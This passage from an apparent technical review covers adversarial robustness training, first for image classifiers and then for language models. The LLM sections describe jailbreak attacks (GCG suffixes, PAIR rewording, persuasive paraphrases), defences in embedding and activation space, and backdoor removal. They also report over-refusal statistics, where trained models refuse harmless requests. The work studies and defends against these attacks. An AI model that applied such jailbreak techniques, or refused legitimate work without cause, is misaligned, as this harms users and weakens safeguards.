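ARMOR-TRADES is the most promising entry for CIFAR-10. Under AutoAttack, it was 2.7 points more accurate than TRADES and 1.9 points more accurate than UDR-TRADES. On clean images, it matched or exceeded TRADES but was 3.6 points less accurate than UDR-TRADES. On CIFAR-100, all three ARMOR variants were 2.0 to 3.0 points less accurate on clean images than the corresponding UDR methods.

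These gains are uncertain. Birrell and Ebrahimi ran only the UDR baseline themselves and copied the others from Bui and colleagues' paper. On CIFAR-10, UDR was also the only baseline that ARMOR barely beat, by 0.2 points. They report no repeated runs or error bars, so differences of a few tenths of a point may be noise.

The CIFAR-100 figures are not comparable with those of papers that attack at 8/255. Comparisons across papers are unreliable even on CIFAR-10, where the network and the budget match. UDR scored 48.4% under AutoAttack here but 42.8% in Liu and colleagues' tests, probably because training stopped at a different point or was tuned differently. ARMOR-UDR's 48.6% therefore doesn't show that it is better than SR-WDRO, which Liu and colleagues measured at 44.1%.

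Some of ARMOR-MART's improvement may also come from its attack loss rather than from reweighting. The original MART attacks with cross-entropy and trains on a different loss, whereas ARMOR's algorithm, as written, attacks with the full MART loss. UDR-MART is formulated the same way, so it is a better baseline than the original MART, and ARMOR-MART beat it by 1.5 points on CIFAR-10.

### A distribution over perturbations

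Wang and colleagues start from the standard objective, in which the attack on each input picks a single worst perturbation. They let the attack pick a probability distribution $q_i$ over the whole ball instead, and charge it for departing from the uniform distribution $u$:

$$\min_\theta\frac1n\sum_i\max_{q_i}\Big\{\mathbb E_{\delta\sim q_i}\big[L(\theta,x_i+\delta,y_i)\big]-\tau D_\phi(q_i\,\|\,u)\Big\}, \qquad D_\phi(q\,\|\,u)=\mathbb E_{\delta\sim u}\Big[\phi\Big(\frac{q(\delta)}{u(\delta)}\Big)\Big].$$

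Here $\phi$ is a convex function with its minimum of zero at 1, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. The dual replaces the search over distributions with a search for one number $\mu$ per example, so that example $i$ contributes

$$\inf_\mu\Big\{\mu+\mathbb E_{\delta\sim u}\big[(\tau\phi)^*\big(L(\theta,x_i+\delta,y_i)-\mu\big)\big]\Big\}, \qquad (\tau\phi)^*(s)=\sup_{t\ge0}\{st-\tau\phi(t)\}.$$

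With a KL penalty, the best $\mu$ has a closed form, and the contribution becomes

$$\tau\ln\mathbb E_{\delta\sim u}\Big[e^{L(\theta,x_i+\delta,y_i)/\tau}\Big].$$

This is again a log-average-exponential, but it runs over the perturbations of one example, whereas ARMOR's runs over the examples.

Suppose that the loss is 3.0 on 1% of the ball around an image and 0.1 on the rest. The penalty then has the following effect:

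| $\tau$ | Share of the attack on the bad 1% | Training loss |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 1% | 0.13 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 77% | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | almost 100% | 2.54 |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 3.00 |

Training with a large $\tau$ amounts to training on random noise, while a very small $\tau$ gives standard adversarial training. Other penalties give different compromises. If the penalty only caps the density of $q_i$, the training loss becomes an average over the part of the ball where the loss is highest. In the example, the worst 5% has an average loss of 0.68. A quadratic penalty assigns zero probability to perturbations whose loss is below a threshold, and it is more numerically stable when $\tau$ is small. Wang and colleagues recommend either KL or the quadratic penalty.

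The softened objective suits noisy inputs, or attackers who find bad perturbations but not always the worst ones. It gives no extra protection against sampling error, because every training example keeps its weight of $1/n$. Wang and colleagues bound the difference between the softened loss on the sample and on new data, but their bound is about the same as existing bounds for standard adversarial training.

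Softening also gives up the guarantee that a low training loss rules out a damaging perturbation, because the penalised value is only a lower bound on the true maximum. The problem is worse in high dimensions, because the penalty compares the attack with a uniform distribution over the ball. A region half as wide as the ball in each of MNIST's 784 dimensions fills only about $10^{-236}$ of it. If the loss of 3.0 occurred on a share of $10^{-100}$ of the ball, it would have almost no influence on the training loss until $\tau$ fell below about 0.013.

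### Training by random sampling

The appeal of the penalty is that training no longer has to search for the worst perturbation. It draws random points in the ball and weights them by $e^{L/\tau}$. A logarithm of an average over few points is biased, however, and using many points for every image would be slow. Wang and colleagues reduce the cost with a multilevel scheme:

1. Draw a level $\ell$ between 0 and 7, with each level half as likely as the one before.
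2. Draw $2^\ell$ random perturbations of the image.
3. Compute the gradient of the softened loss from all of them, and subtract the average of the gradients from the two halves (at level 0, subtract nothing).
4. Divide the result by the probability of drawing that level.

The scheme draws only about four points per image, but on average its corrections add up to the gradient from 128 points. For convex losses, the total number of samples needed to come within $\delta$ of the optimum grows roughly as $1/\delta^2$. For networks with a smooth loss and a KL penalty, the number needed to reach a gradient of size $\delta$ grows roughly as $1/\delta^4$.

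These rates do not remove the difficulty of the original NP-hard problem, because they depend on a constant that can be very large. The bound on the variance of the gradients for networks contains the factor $e^{4B/\tau}$, where $B$ is the largest possible loss. With $B = 5$ and $\tau = 0.9$, this factor is over 4 billion, and it grows without limit as $\tau$ approaches zero and the objective approaches the true worst case.

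### Three regimes for small perturbations

When both $\epsilon$ and $\tau$ are small, the softened objective is approximately the ordinary loss plus a penalty on its gradient with respect to the input. The form of the penalty depends on the ratio of $\epsilon$ to $\tau$. Let $b$ be a uniformly random point in the unit ball of the attack norm. For a KL penalty, each example adds:

| Ratio | Added term |
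|---|---|
| $\epsilon/\tau\to\infty$ | $\epsilon\,\|\nabla_xL\|_*$ |
| $\epsilon/\tau\to C$ | $\frac{\epsilon}{C}\ln\mathbb E_b\big[e^{C\,\nabla_xL\cdot b}\big]$ |
| $\epsilon/\tau\to0$ | $\frac{\epsilon^2}{2\tau}\mathrm{Var}_b\big(\nabla_xL\cdot b\big)$ |

When $\epsilon$ is much larger than $\tau$, the penalty is the dual norm of the gradient, as in standard adversarial training with a small budget. When $\epsilon$ is much smaller than $\tau$, the penalty depends only on the variance of the change in loss. When the two are comparable, the penalty interpolates between these cases. Wang and colleagues state only that the error of the variance approximation is smaller than $\epsilon$. The variance term is also smaller than $\epsilon$, but the argument in their proof shows that the error is smaller than the variance term.

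In the variance regime, the choice of attack norm loses most of its effect. The l1, l2 and l-infinity balls are all symmetric, so the coordinates of $b$ are uncorrelated and have equal variances. The variance is therefore a multiple of the squared l2 norm of the gradient. The multiple is 1/3 for an l-infinity ball and $1/(d+2)$ for an l2 ball.

A gradient with 784 entries of 0.01 and a gradient with a single nonzero entry of 0.28 both have an l2 norm of 0.28, so the variance penalty is the same for both. Their l1 norms are 7.84 and 0.28, so a worst-case l-infinity attack does 28 times as much damage in the first case. Someone who picks the l-infinity norm for its effect on the gradient's l1 norm will lose that effect if they soften the attack too much.

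### Experiments with the softened attack

Wang and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on MNIST, the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST and the handwritten Japanese characters of Kuzushiji-MNIST. They used a KL penalty with $\epsilon = 0.45$ and $\tau = 0.9$, which corresponds to the middle regime with $C = 0.5$. They compared this with ordinary training, training on a single gradient step and training on 15 gradient steps. The tests added either uniform random noise or 15-step gradient attacks, in the l2 and l-infinity norms. Their method had the lowest error rates throughout, and its advantage was largest at large perturbations.

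The results for random noise are what we would expect from the objective, but those for the gradient attacks need more checking. Training on points all over the ball may flatten the loss and leave an attack with little gradient to follow. Li and colleagues found this failure in MNIST networks that had seemed robust to l2 attacks. The tests of this method did not include AutoAttack, a gradient-free search or CIFAR images.

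The same idea helped a reinforcement learning system that balances a pole on a moving cart. Wang and colleagues softened the worst case over small changes to the system's state and tested it after altering the physics, with ten trials in each setting:

| Environment | Ordinary training | Softened worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 469 | 487 |
| Pole twice as heavy | 188 | 394 |
| Pole half as long | 356 | 443 |
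| Gravity five times as strong | 271 | 418 |

Higher scores are better. This comparison shows the value of some robustness, but it doesn't show that softening beats a hard worst case, because it didn't include one. A simulated pricing problem, with 50 trials in each setting, compared the two more directly. The softened version earned more than a hard worst case approximated by a single gradient step, and the hard version generally did worse than training with no robustness. As with the max strategy in Maini and colleagues' experiments, an objective that training can optimise well may be better than a stricter one that it optimises badly.

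### Two related frameworks

Other researchers have combined transport with divergences in more general ways. *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Liu, Van Parys and Lam, 2023) takes the smallest f-divergence, a family that includes KL and the α-divergences, over a transport ball. Transport and reweighting have separate budgets, so the transport radius stays fixed however much reweighting occurs in the worst case. HR and SR-WDRO have the same structure.

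Blanchet, Kuhn and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Distributionally Robust Optimization via Optimal Transport Theory*, attach a weight to each example and transport the example and weight together. A single cost function covers changes to both, and the weights must average 1 so that the total probability stays at 1. For ARMOR with KL, the cost per example is $r\,c(x',x)+r\ln r$, as above. Birrell and Ebrahimi confirm that, under suitable assumptions, the two approaches lead to the same finite-dimensional problem for f-divergences.

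Neither approach clearly contains the other. ARMOR's theory also covers Rényi divergences and penalties on the variance of the loss, which may not fit into a cost per example. Both 2023 papers assume the data lie in a compact set, but much of ARMOR's theory does not. This matters little for images, because their pixel values are bounded.

### Statistical guarantees from 2026

*Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, by Jeremiah Birrell and Xiaoxi Shen, shows that the lowest worst-case loss on a sample converges to the lowest worst-case loss on the true distribution as the sample grows. Both losses use the same radius, which stays fixed as the sample grows. This suits adversarial training, since more data doesn't weaken an attacker. Liu, Van Parys and Lam show only that the sample value is probably an upper bound.

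Their result for transport alone assumes that the loss lies between 0 and $\beta$ and changes at a limited rate as the input moves, and that the inputs come from a convex set. It covers soft attack balls like UDR's, which earlier guarantees for Wasserstein distances did not. For any $s>0$, the chance that the sample value falls short of the true one by at least $2D_n+s$ is at most

$$e^{-2ns^2/\beta^2},$$

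and the same bound holds for an overshoot. $D_n$ measures the complexity of the set of losses that the model can represent, and it tends to zero under further assumptions.

The exponential part shrinks quickly. With $\beta = 5$, 50,000 examples and a 5% chance of failure, $s$ is only 0.027. For a large network, $D_n$ is probably much larger than $s$, as was Sinha and colleagues' term of order $\sqrt{k/n}$.

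Adding reweighting makes the guarantee more demanding. The result then applies only to classification, with different complexity terms and two additional terms in the probability of failure. One depends on the divergence. The other is

$$\sum_y e^{-2n(p_y-p_0)^2},$$

where $p_y$ is the probability of class $y$ and $p_0$ is a constant that the proof chooses. For CIFAR-10 and $p_0 = 0.05$, this sum is negligible. For the hundred classes of CIFAR-100 and $p_0 = 0.005$, it is about 8, which makes the bound useless, although a $p_0$ of 0.002 would reduce it to 0.17.

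The guarantee may also not cover the version of ARMOR with the best results on CIFAR-10. TRADES compares the predictions for an attacked image with those for the clean one. In the transport-only theorem, Birrell and Shen allow for this comparison by treating the clean image as part of the label. The reweighted theorem sums over all labels, and that sum would be enormous because almost every label would contain a different clean image. This theorem therefore seems to fit ARMOR-UDR better than ARMOR-TRADES or ARMOR-MART.

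## Language models: training in embedding space, facing attacks in text

Researchers can train and test an image classifier on perturbations of the same shape and size. This is seldom possible with language models, because text has no equivalent of a faint change to every pixel. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an attacker has to replace, add or remove whole tokens. But the model's first layer turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and those numbers can change by any amount. Many methods therefore train on small perturbations of the embeddings, or of the activations in later layers, even though attacks on the finished model will be written in text.

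Most of this work concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts that lead a model to answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Some attacks, most famously greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), search for a string of tokens to append to the request. Others, such as PAIR, have a second language model reword the request until the target model answers it.

Searching through tokens for an attack takes a lot of computation. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, count 2,570 passes through the model for each attack in R2D2, an earlier method that trains on GCG suffixes, but only 20 for their own attack on embeddings. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) still gives the computation required as the reason for perturbing embeddings rather than tokens.

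### What a ball around the embeddings contains

For a prompt with $n$ tokens, Xhonneux and colleagues let the attack add a perturbation $\delta_i$ to each token's embedding, subject to

$$\max_{i}\|\delta_i\|_2\le\epsilon.$$

Perturbations are measured by l2 within each token and l-infinity across tokens, so the attack can shift every token's embedding by the full budget at once. The budget is often between 0.05 and 0.1 times the average embedding norm.

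Such a ball rarely contains another token, so the original prompt is usually the only real text in it. Two embeddings of average length with cosine similarity $c$ lie $\sqrt{2(1-c)}$ average lengths apart. With a budget of 0.075, one falls inside the other's ball only if $c$ exceeds 0.997. At a cosine of 0.5, the distance between them is about 13 times the budget.

Appended suffixes and most paraphrases also change the number of tokens. The ball contains only sequences of $n$ embeddings, so it excludes longer prompts however large the budget. For images, robustness in one norm guarantees robustness in a small ball of another. Robustness in an embedding ball gives no such guarantee for most text attacks, so any protection against them depends on how the model generalises.

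The ball also contains points useless to an attacker. *MixAT* (2025), which perturbs the embeddings of paraphrased prompts, gives an example where the perturbation made the model repeat the word "the" instead of producing a harmful answer.

### Training towards a refusal and away from a harmful answer

Xhonneux and colleagues call their main method continuous adversarial training, or CAT. It needs a set of harmful requests $x$, each with a refusal $y$ and a harmful answer $\hat y$, and a set of ordinary conversations. Training works as follows:

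1. Take ten gradient steps on the embeddings of $x$ to make $\hat y$ more likely, keeping every token's perturbation within the budget.
2. Update the model to make $y$ more likely and $\hat y$ less likely at the perturbed embeddings.
3. In the same update, train the model to give the recorded answers in the ordinary conversations, without any perturbation.

Leaving out the weights on the terms, the update minimises

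$$\underbrace{-\ln p(y\,|\,x+\delta)}_{\text{towards the refusal}}\;+\;\underbrace{\ln p(\hat y\,|\,x+\delta)}_{\text{away from the harmful answer}}\;-\;\underbrace{\ln p(y_u\,|\,x_u)}_{\text{usefulness}},$$

where $x_u$ and $y_u$ come from the ordinary conversations. The developers of R2D2, who introduced this combination, found that without the usefulness term a model could end up refusing everything.

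The attack and the update use different losses, because the attack's loss depends only on the harmful answer. Suppose one perturbation gives the harmful answer a probability of 0.02 and the refusal 0.60, while another gives them 0.01 and 0.10. The attack picks the first. But the first two terms of the training loss add up to −3.40 for the first and −2.30 for the second, so the attack misses the perturbation where their sum is higher. Xhonneux and colleagues suggest a separate attack that makes the refusal less likely, but leave it for future work because it would take more computation.

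The away term has no lower limit, and Xhonneux and colleagues found that it tended to dominate training and make models refuse harmless requests, so they clamp it once it falls below a chosen value. A penalty of $-\ln(1-p(\hat y\,|\,x+\delta))$ would level off without clamping. When the harmful answer's probability falls from 0.01 to 0.001, this penalty falls by only 0.009, whereas the away term falls by 2.3. They tried this penalty but could not find a model that was both robust and useful.

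Their second method, CAPO, replaces the three terms with a comparison to the original model $p_0$:

$$\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2,\qquad h=\ln\frac{p(y\,|\,x+\delta)}{p_0(y\,|\,x)}-\ln\frac{p(\hat y\,|\,x+\delta)}{p_0(\hat y\,|\,x)}.$$

At $\beta=0.25$, the loss is lowest when $h=2$. The ratio of the refusal's probability to the harmful answer's is then $e^2\approx 7.4$ times what it was in the original model without an attack. A larger $h$ raises the loss again, which discourages the model from drifting far from the original, so CAPO does not need to train on ordinary conversations.

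### Perturbing hidden activations

Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs the activations inside the network. In 2024, Stephen Casper and colleagues used an untargeted version, in which the attack pushes the model away from the desired output but not toward a particular bad one. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) used a targeted version, in which the attack pushes the model toward a harmful answer.

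They perturb the residual stream, the running list of numbers for each token that every layer reads and adds to. For jailbreaks, the attack acts on four layers spread through the network, with a separate l2 limit for each. It changes only the positions of the prompt and leaves those of the answer alone. The two losses mirror each other:

$$\text{attack:}\;\min_\delta\,\big[-\ln p(\hat y)-\ln(1-p(y))\big],\qquad \text{update:}\;\min_\theta\,\big[-\ln p(y)-\ln(1-p(\hat y))\big],$$

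with every probability taken under the perturbation. The update therefore uses the penalty that Xhonneux and colleagues had rejected. It also includes a term for ordinary conversations without perturbations, either cross-entropy on the recorded answers or the KL divergence from the original model's predictions to the new ones. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the KL version generally worked better.

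The argument for attacking later layers, which Sheshadri and colleagues present as a hypothesis, is that these layers represent concepts more abstractly, so a small change there might match a change of wording that no small change to the embeddings could imitate.

Their experiments with backdoors support it. A backdoor is harmful behaviour that someone has trained a model to show only when the prompt contains a secret trigger. They tried to remove five backdoors without knowing the triggers. For one of them, the harmlessness score with the trigger present was −10.1 before training, −4.3 after ordinary preference training and 2.5 after preference training with latent attacks. All five scores improved substantially, although the perturbations never involved the triggers.

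### Moving the centre of the ball

MixAT keeps CAT's l2 ball and training losses but often places the ball around a paraphrase of the request. If $\mathcal R(x)$ is the set of paraphrases, its attack set is

$$\{x'+\delta:\; x'\in\mathcal R(x),\; \|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon\}.$$

For each batch, the method uses either the original requests or paraphrases based on randomly chosen persuasion strategies, with equal probability, then runs CAT's attack on the embeddings. Only the embedding step searches for a worst case, since the paraphrase is chosen at random. A variant called DualAT trains on either an unperturbed paraphrase or a perturbed original, so it covers both types of change but never combines them in one example.

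| Method | Measure that limits the attack | What the attack seeks | What the update minimises |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAT | l2 distance from each token's embedding | A more likely harmful answer | Cross-entropy on the refusal, log-probability of the harmful answer, cross-entropy on ordinary conversations |
| CAPO | As CAT | As CAT | Squared distance from a target log-ratio |
| Targeted LAT | l2 distance from the activations in each attacked layer | A more likely harmful answer and a less likely refusal | Cross-entropy on the refusal, penalty on the harmful answer, cross-entropy or KL on ordinary conversations |
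| MixAT | l2 distance from the embeddings of the request or a paraphrase | As CAT | As CAT |

### Results on attacks in text

The 2024 experiments showed that training on embedding attacks can also protect against text attacks, but more against some than others. On the Mistral-7B model, CAT cut GCG's success rate from 87.5% to 17.5%, but PAIR's only from 90.0% to 77.5%. Training on one text attack does not guarantee protection against others either. In the MixAT experiments, GCG never succeeded against R2D2, which had been trained on it, but persuasive paraphrases succeeded on 65% of requests.

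Sheshadri and colleagues combined embedding and latent attacks on Llama-3-8B. Compared with refusal training without attacks, this lowered PAIR's success rate from 14.3% to 3.3% and GCG's from 3.9% to 0.9%. The score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell from 63.9% to 61.3%. On Llama-2-7B, training with embedding attacks alone already brought every success rate down to 4.3% or less, though adding latent attacks gave the best average robustness. With a different automatic grader, PAIR's success rate against the embedding-only model was 17.7% instead of 3.0%, so the absolute figures are uncertain.

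In MixAT's broader evaluation, a request counts as broken if any of seven kinds of prompt succeeds, including the plain request. The last column below gives the share of 250 harmless requests in the XSTest benchmark that each model answered. The CAT models were retrained, and the LAT model is the one its developers released.

| Model | Training | PAIR succeeds | GCG succeeds | Any attack succeeds | Harmless requests answered |
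|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | None | 97.5% | 85.0% | 100% | 98.8% |
| | CAT | 55.0% | 12.5% | 67.5% | 50.0% |
| | Paraphrases only | 15.0% | 55.0% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| | DualAT | 15.0% | 10.0% | 22.5% | 47.2% |
| | MixAT | 0.0% | 12.5% | 15.0% | 74.0% |
| | MixAT with GCG | 5.0% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 67.5% | 47.5% | 90.0% | 98.0% |
| | CAT | 70.0% | 7.5% | 82.5% | 48.4% |
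| | LAT | 20.0% | 0.0% | 40.0% | 63.6% |
| | MixAT | 2.5% | 22.5% | 25.0% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | None | 97.5% | 70.0% | 100% | 98.8% |
| | CAT | 65.0% | 12.5% | 82.5% | 42.0% |
| | MixAT | 2.5% | 7.5% | 7.5% | 47.2% |

MixAT's advantage over CAT is almost entirely against attacks that reword the request. Mixing paraphrases into training fixed this weakness, which was CAT's main one, but did not make the model more robust to every attack. PAIR was not used in MixAT's training, but it resembles the paraphrases that were. Against GCG, which resembles those paraphrases less, MixAT did as well as CAT on Zephyr, worse on Llama-3 and slightly better on Qwen. Another held-out attack, which fills the prompt with examples of compliance, succeeded 8% of the time against MixAT on Llama-3 and never against CAT or LAT.

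The attack rates in the table come from only 40 requests, so each request changes a rate by 2.5 percentage points. In a test on 240 requests, without the compute-heavy GCG attack, at least one attack succeeded on 6.7% of requests against MixAT and 56.2% against the released CAT model, a gap too large to be noise.

Rankings based on one attack can be much less stable. Xhonneux and colleagues reported that PAIR succeeded against Zephyr 10% of the time after CAT, and 40% or 60% after R2D2 (their text and table disagree). In the MixAT experiments, PAIR succeeded 42.5% of the time against the released CAT model and 7.5% against the released R2D2 model, which reverses the order. PAIR is randomized, and three runs against the same CAT model succeeded on 42.5%, 17.5% and 5.0% of requests.

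Adding GCG suffixes to a tenth of MixAT's training examples mostly closed the remaining gap, but took a lot of compute. Shorter suffixes might reduce the compute needed. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites 2025 results by Fu and colleagues that training on suffixes of one length can protect against quadratically longer ones.

### Over-refusal

All methods that perturb embeddings or activations made models refuse more harmless requests. Zephyr and Qwen2.5-32B answered more of these requests when trained with MixAT than with CAT, but Llama-3 answered fewer. The Zephyr result also depends on the training seed, with the models from three runs answering 62.8%, 74.0% and 88.4% of the requests.

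Some of this over-refusal comes from the harmful requests used in training. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that most were blunt commands, so a model could learn to refuse requests because of their grammar instead of their content. R2D2 answered only 42.5% of 40 harmless requests phrased as blunt commands. It refused to tell a story when commanded to but complied when asked politely. It also answered some harmful requests when they were phrased politely.

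Paraphrases break the link between style and refusal. In a run that placed every embedding ball around a paraphrase, MixAT answered 93.6% of harmless requests, and the attacks together succeeded on 12.5% of harmful ones. Both figures were better than at the default setting, but 7.5% of plain harmful requests succeeded, up from zero. This was a single run, so the setting needs testing with more seeds, but it would be worth trying before a new loss.

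### Compute

Training on embeddings takes far less compute than training on GCG suffixes, but the size of the reduction depends on whether one counts passes through the model or GPU hours. Xhonneux and colleagues found that R2D2 needed about 300 times as many forward and backward passes as CAPO and 708 times as many as CAT. Sheshadri and colleagues found a similar ratio of passes for their method, over 700, but only a 36-fold reduction in GPU hours. Counting passes probably overstates the reduction because GCG can score many candidate suffixes in parallel.

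*MixAT* estimates these costs for training Zephyr-7B:

| Training | Steps | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 2,000 | $192 |
| CAT | 760 | $20 |
| LAT | 100 | $8 |
| MixAT | 300 | $11 |
| MixAT with GCG | 300 | $80 |

MixAT takes less compute to train than CAT only because it trains for fewer steps, since each step took about 50% longer on the same hardware. A CAT run on MixAT's shorter schedule had a combined attack success rate of 75.0%, so the shorter schedule does not explain MixAT's robustness.

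Reusing old attacks may save computation, but it made models trained with MixAT less robust. Generating all the perturbations on the original model, instead of updating them during training, raised the combined attack success rate from 15.0% to 25.0% on Zephyr and from 25.0% to 55.0% on Llama-3.

### Varying the attack while keeping the training loss

Few experiments seem to change the perturbation's norm, radius or layer while keeping the training loss fixed, so it is hard to say which of these matters. The simplest check is to remove the perturbations altogether. When Xhonneux and colleagues did this for the small Gemma model, training it with CAPO's loss alone, GCG's success rate fell only from 70.0% to 67.5%. Training with ten-step attacks lowered it to 17.5%, and training with one-step attacks lowered it to 7.5%. The perturbations are therefore essential, but taking more attack steps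 did not help in this test.

The clearest comparison is between MixAT, which centres the perturbation ball on paraphrased requests, and DualAT, which trains on paraphrases and perturbed requests separately. The MixAT experiments used CAT's losses throughout and varied the share of paraphrased examples from 10% to 90%. Averaged over the nine settings, at least one attack succeeded on 13.9% of requests for MixAT and 37.8% for DualAT, so perturbing the paraphrases worked better. Even at a 10% share, MixAT's rate was 22.5%, compared with 75.0% for CAT on the same schedule.

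Xhonneux and colleagues trained seven Gemma models with different attack radii and values of $\beta$, and their reports of the effect of radius conflict. The main text states that larger radii made models more robust and less useful, but the appendix describes the opposite. They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, which would make embedding attacks a useful proxy that takes less compute. However, the p-value of 0.0075 implies that they calculated this correlation from only four models.

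*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) supports larger budgets in a simplified model, where a larger embedding radius lowers an upper bound on the robust risk in the input space. The model multiplies each input by a matrix to get its embedding, so a ball of radius $\epsilon$ in embedding space corresponds to an ellipsoid of inputs whose half-widths are $\epsilon$ divided by the matrix's singular values. With singular values of 2 and 0.5 and $\epsilon = 1$, the attack covers input changes of up to 0.5 in one direction and 2 in the other. The paper proposes penalising the variance of the singular values, which makes this coverage more even. But the model's inputs are continuous vectors, so the theory leaves out the discrete choice of words that makes text difficult.

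*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) uses a cleaner design for comparing radii. It trains the small GPT-2 model on the same text in the same order with l2 budgets of 0.05, 0.075 and 0.10 times the average embedding length, and two weights on the adversarial loss. However, it studies the model's internal representations and circuits, not its resistance to jailbreaks.

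Sheshadri and colleagues report that attacking several layers usually worked better than attacking one, but they give no systematic comparison. They also tested a differently shaped ball, because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. This version rescales the directions to have equal variance before applying the limit. They tried both balls when training a model to forget the Harry Potter books, and measured how much it still revealed when given a summary. With the ordinary ball, latent attacks lowered that score from 0.116 to 0.039 but also lowered MMLU by 1.7 points. With the rescaled ball, the score fell only from 0.130 to 0.119, while MMLU rose by 0.8 points. The experiment with the rescaled ball also trained small add-on matrices instead of the full weights, so the ball's shape may not explain the difference. None of these experiments compares l2 with l1 or l-infinity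 under the same update, so the usual choice of l2 remains largely untested.

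## Testing whether the mixture improved worst-case robustness

Almost every robust accuracy quoted so far is an upper bound, because the attack behind it may have missed perturbations that would fool the model. A new training objective can therefore raise the measured accuracy either by making the model more robust or by making the attack less effective. The following procedure helps to tell these apart, and to separate the effect of the mixture from other differences in training:

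1. Before training, fix the norms and budgets of the test attacks.
2. Train the new objective and a plain baseline on the same network, data and amount of compute, with early stopping and weight averaging for both.
3. Train further versions with one of the added measures switched off at a time.
4. Repeat every version with several random seeds.
5. Keep two checkpoints from each run, the best one on validation images and the final one.
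6. Attack both checkpoints with losses and norms that training did not use, and with at least one search that needs no gradients.
7. Report clean accuracy, accuracy in each norm and union accuracy.

### Fixing the threat

The test budget should be set before anyone sees the results, so that no one can pick the one at which the new method looks best. It should also stay the same when the training budget changes, because a larger training budget can raise robust accuracy even with the same loss function. If the claim is about unforeseen attacks, one norm should be left out of both training and tuning.

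For methods based on a Wasserstein distance, researchers must also specify whether the attack's limit applies to every image or only to the average across images. *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (2023) points out that researchers who used the average limit to motivate their training methods had tested only attacks with a limit per image. Such tests are fair for an ordinary attacker, but they don't support a claim of distributional robustness.

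### How AutoAttack works

*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises a 2019 checklist by Carlini and others, which recommends attacks adapted to the defence, a diverse set of attacks, and checks that each attack has converged. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, Croce and Hein found that even papers trying to follow these guidelines could overestimate robustness. Their AutoAttack therefore needs no tuning. Its four searches are:

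1. APGD on the cross-entropy loss, for 100 steps.
2. APGD on a loss called DLR, aimed at each of nine wrong classes in turn.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, again with nine target classes.
4. Square Attack, which tries random changes for up to 5,000 queries and uses only the model's scores.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. APGD differs from PGD mainly in its step size, which starts at twice the attack budget. At set points in the search, APGD halves the step size if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss or if the best loss has stopped improving. It then continues from the best point found so far.

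The second loss guards against very confident models. If the correct class has the highest score, the basic version of DLR is

$$-\frac{z_{(1)}-z_{(2)}}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(1)}$, $z_{(2)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the three highest scores. For scores of 10, 8 and 2, it equals −0.25. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves both the predictions and DLR unchanged, but it pushes the probability of the correct class so close to 1 that ordinary computer arithmetic rounds the cross-entropy gradient to zero. An attack on cross-entropy then has nothing to follow.

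The attacks fail on different models. These are accuracies for four CIFAR-10 networks from Croce and Hein's tests:

| Network | Reported by its developers | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| Defence A | 31.4% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| Defence B | 52.4% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |
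| Defence C | 58.6% | 59.1% | 33.6% | 31.2% | 64.2% | 29.4% |

Defence B classified 79.3% of clean images correctly. FAB did not fool it on any image, while the gradient-free search was the most effective attack. For defence C, the four attacks together found more errors than any one of them alone because they succeeded on different images. AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the developers had reported for all but one of 49 models, and by more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them.

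Croce and Hein describe AutoAttack as a minimal test. It doesn't adapt to unusual components, such as the router that Zhang and Wang attacked in their own mixture of experts. Models with random components also need a modified version, which averages 20 gradients at each step and leaves out FAB. AutoAttack's score applies to a single budget and doesn't show how many successful perturbations it missed.

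### Minimum-norm attack ensembles

*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) addresses the last two problems with attacks that search for the smallest perturbation that makes the model misclassify each image. The measured robust accuracy at $\epsilon$ is the share of images whose smallest known perturbation exceeds $\epsilon$, so a single run gives the robust accuracy at every budget.

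Suppose the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification is 0.6 on each of four images for model A, and 0.3, 0.3, 1.5 and 1.5 for model B. At a budget of 0.5, A has a robust accuracy of 100% and B has 50%. At a budget of 1.0, A has 0% and B still has 50%.

Scionis and colleagues run a pool of existing attacks and a new version of APGD, then take the smallest perturbation that any attack found for each image. They call the resulting curve the attack frontier and compare smaller ensembles against it. To build an ensemble, they repeatedly give more queries (forward or backward passes through the model) to whichever attack brings the ensemble closest to the frontier per extra query, up to a total of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image.

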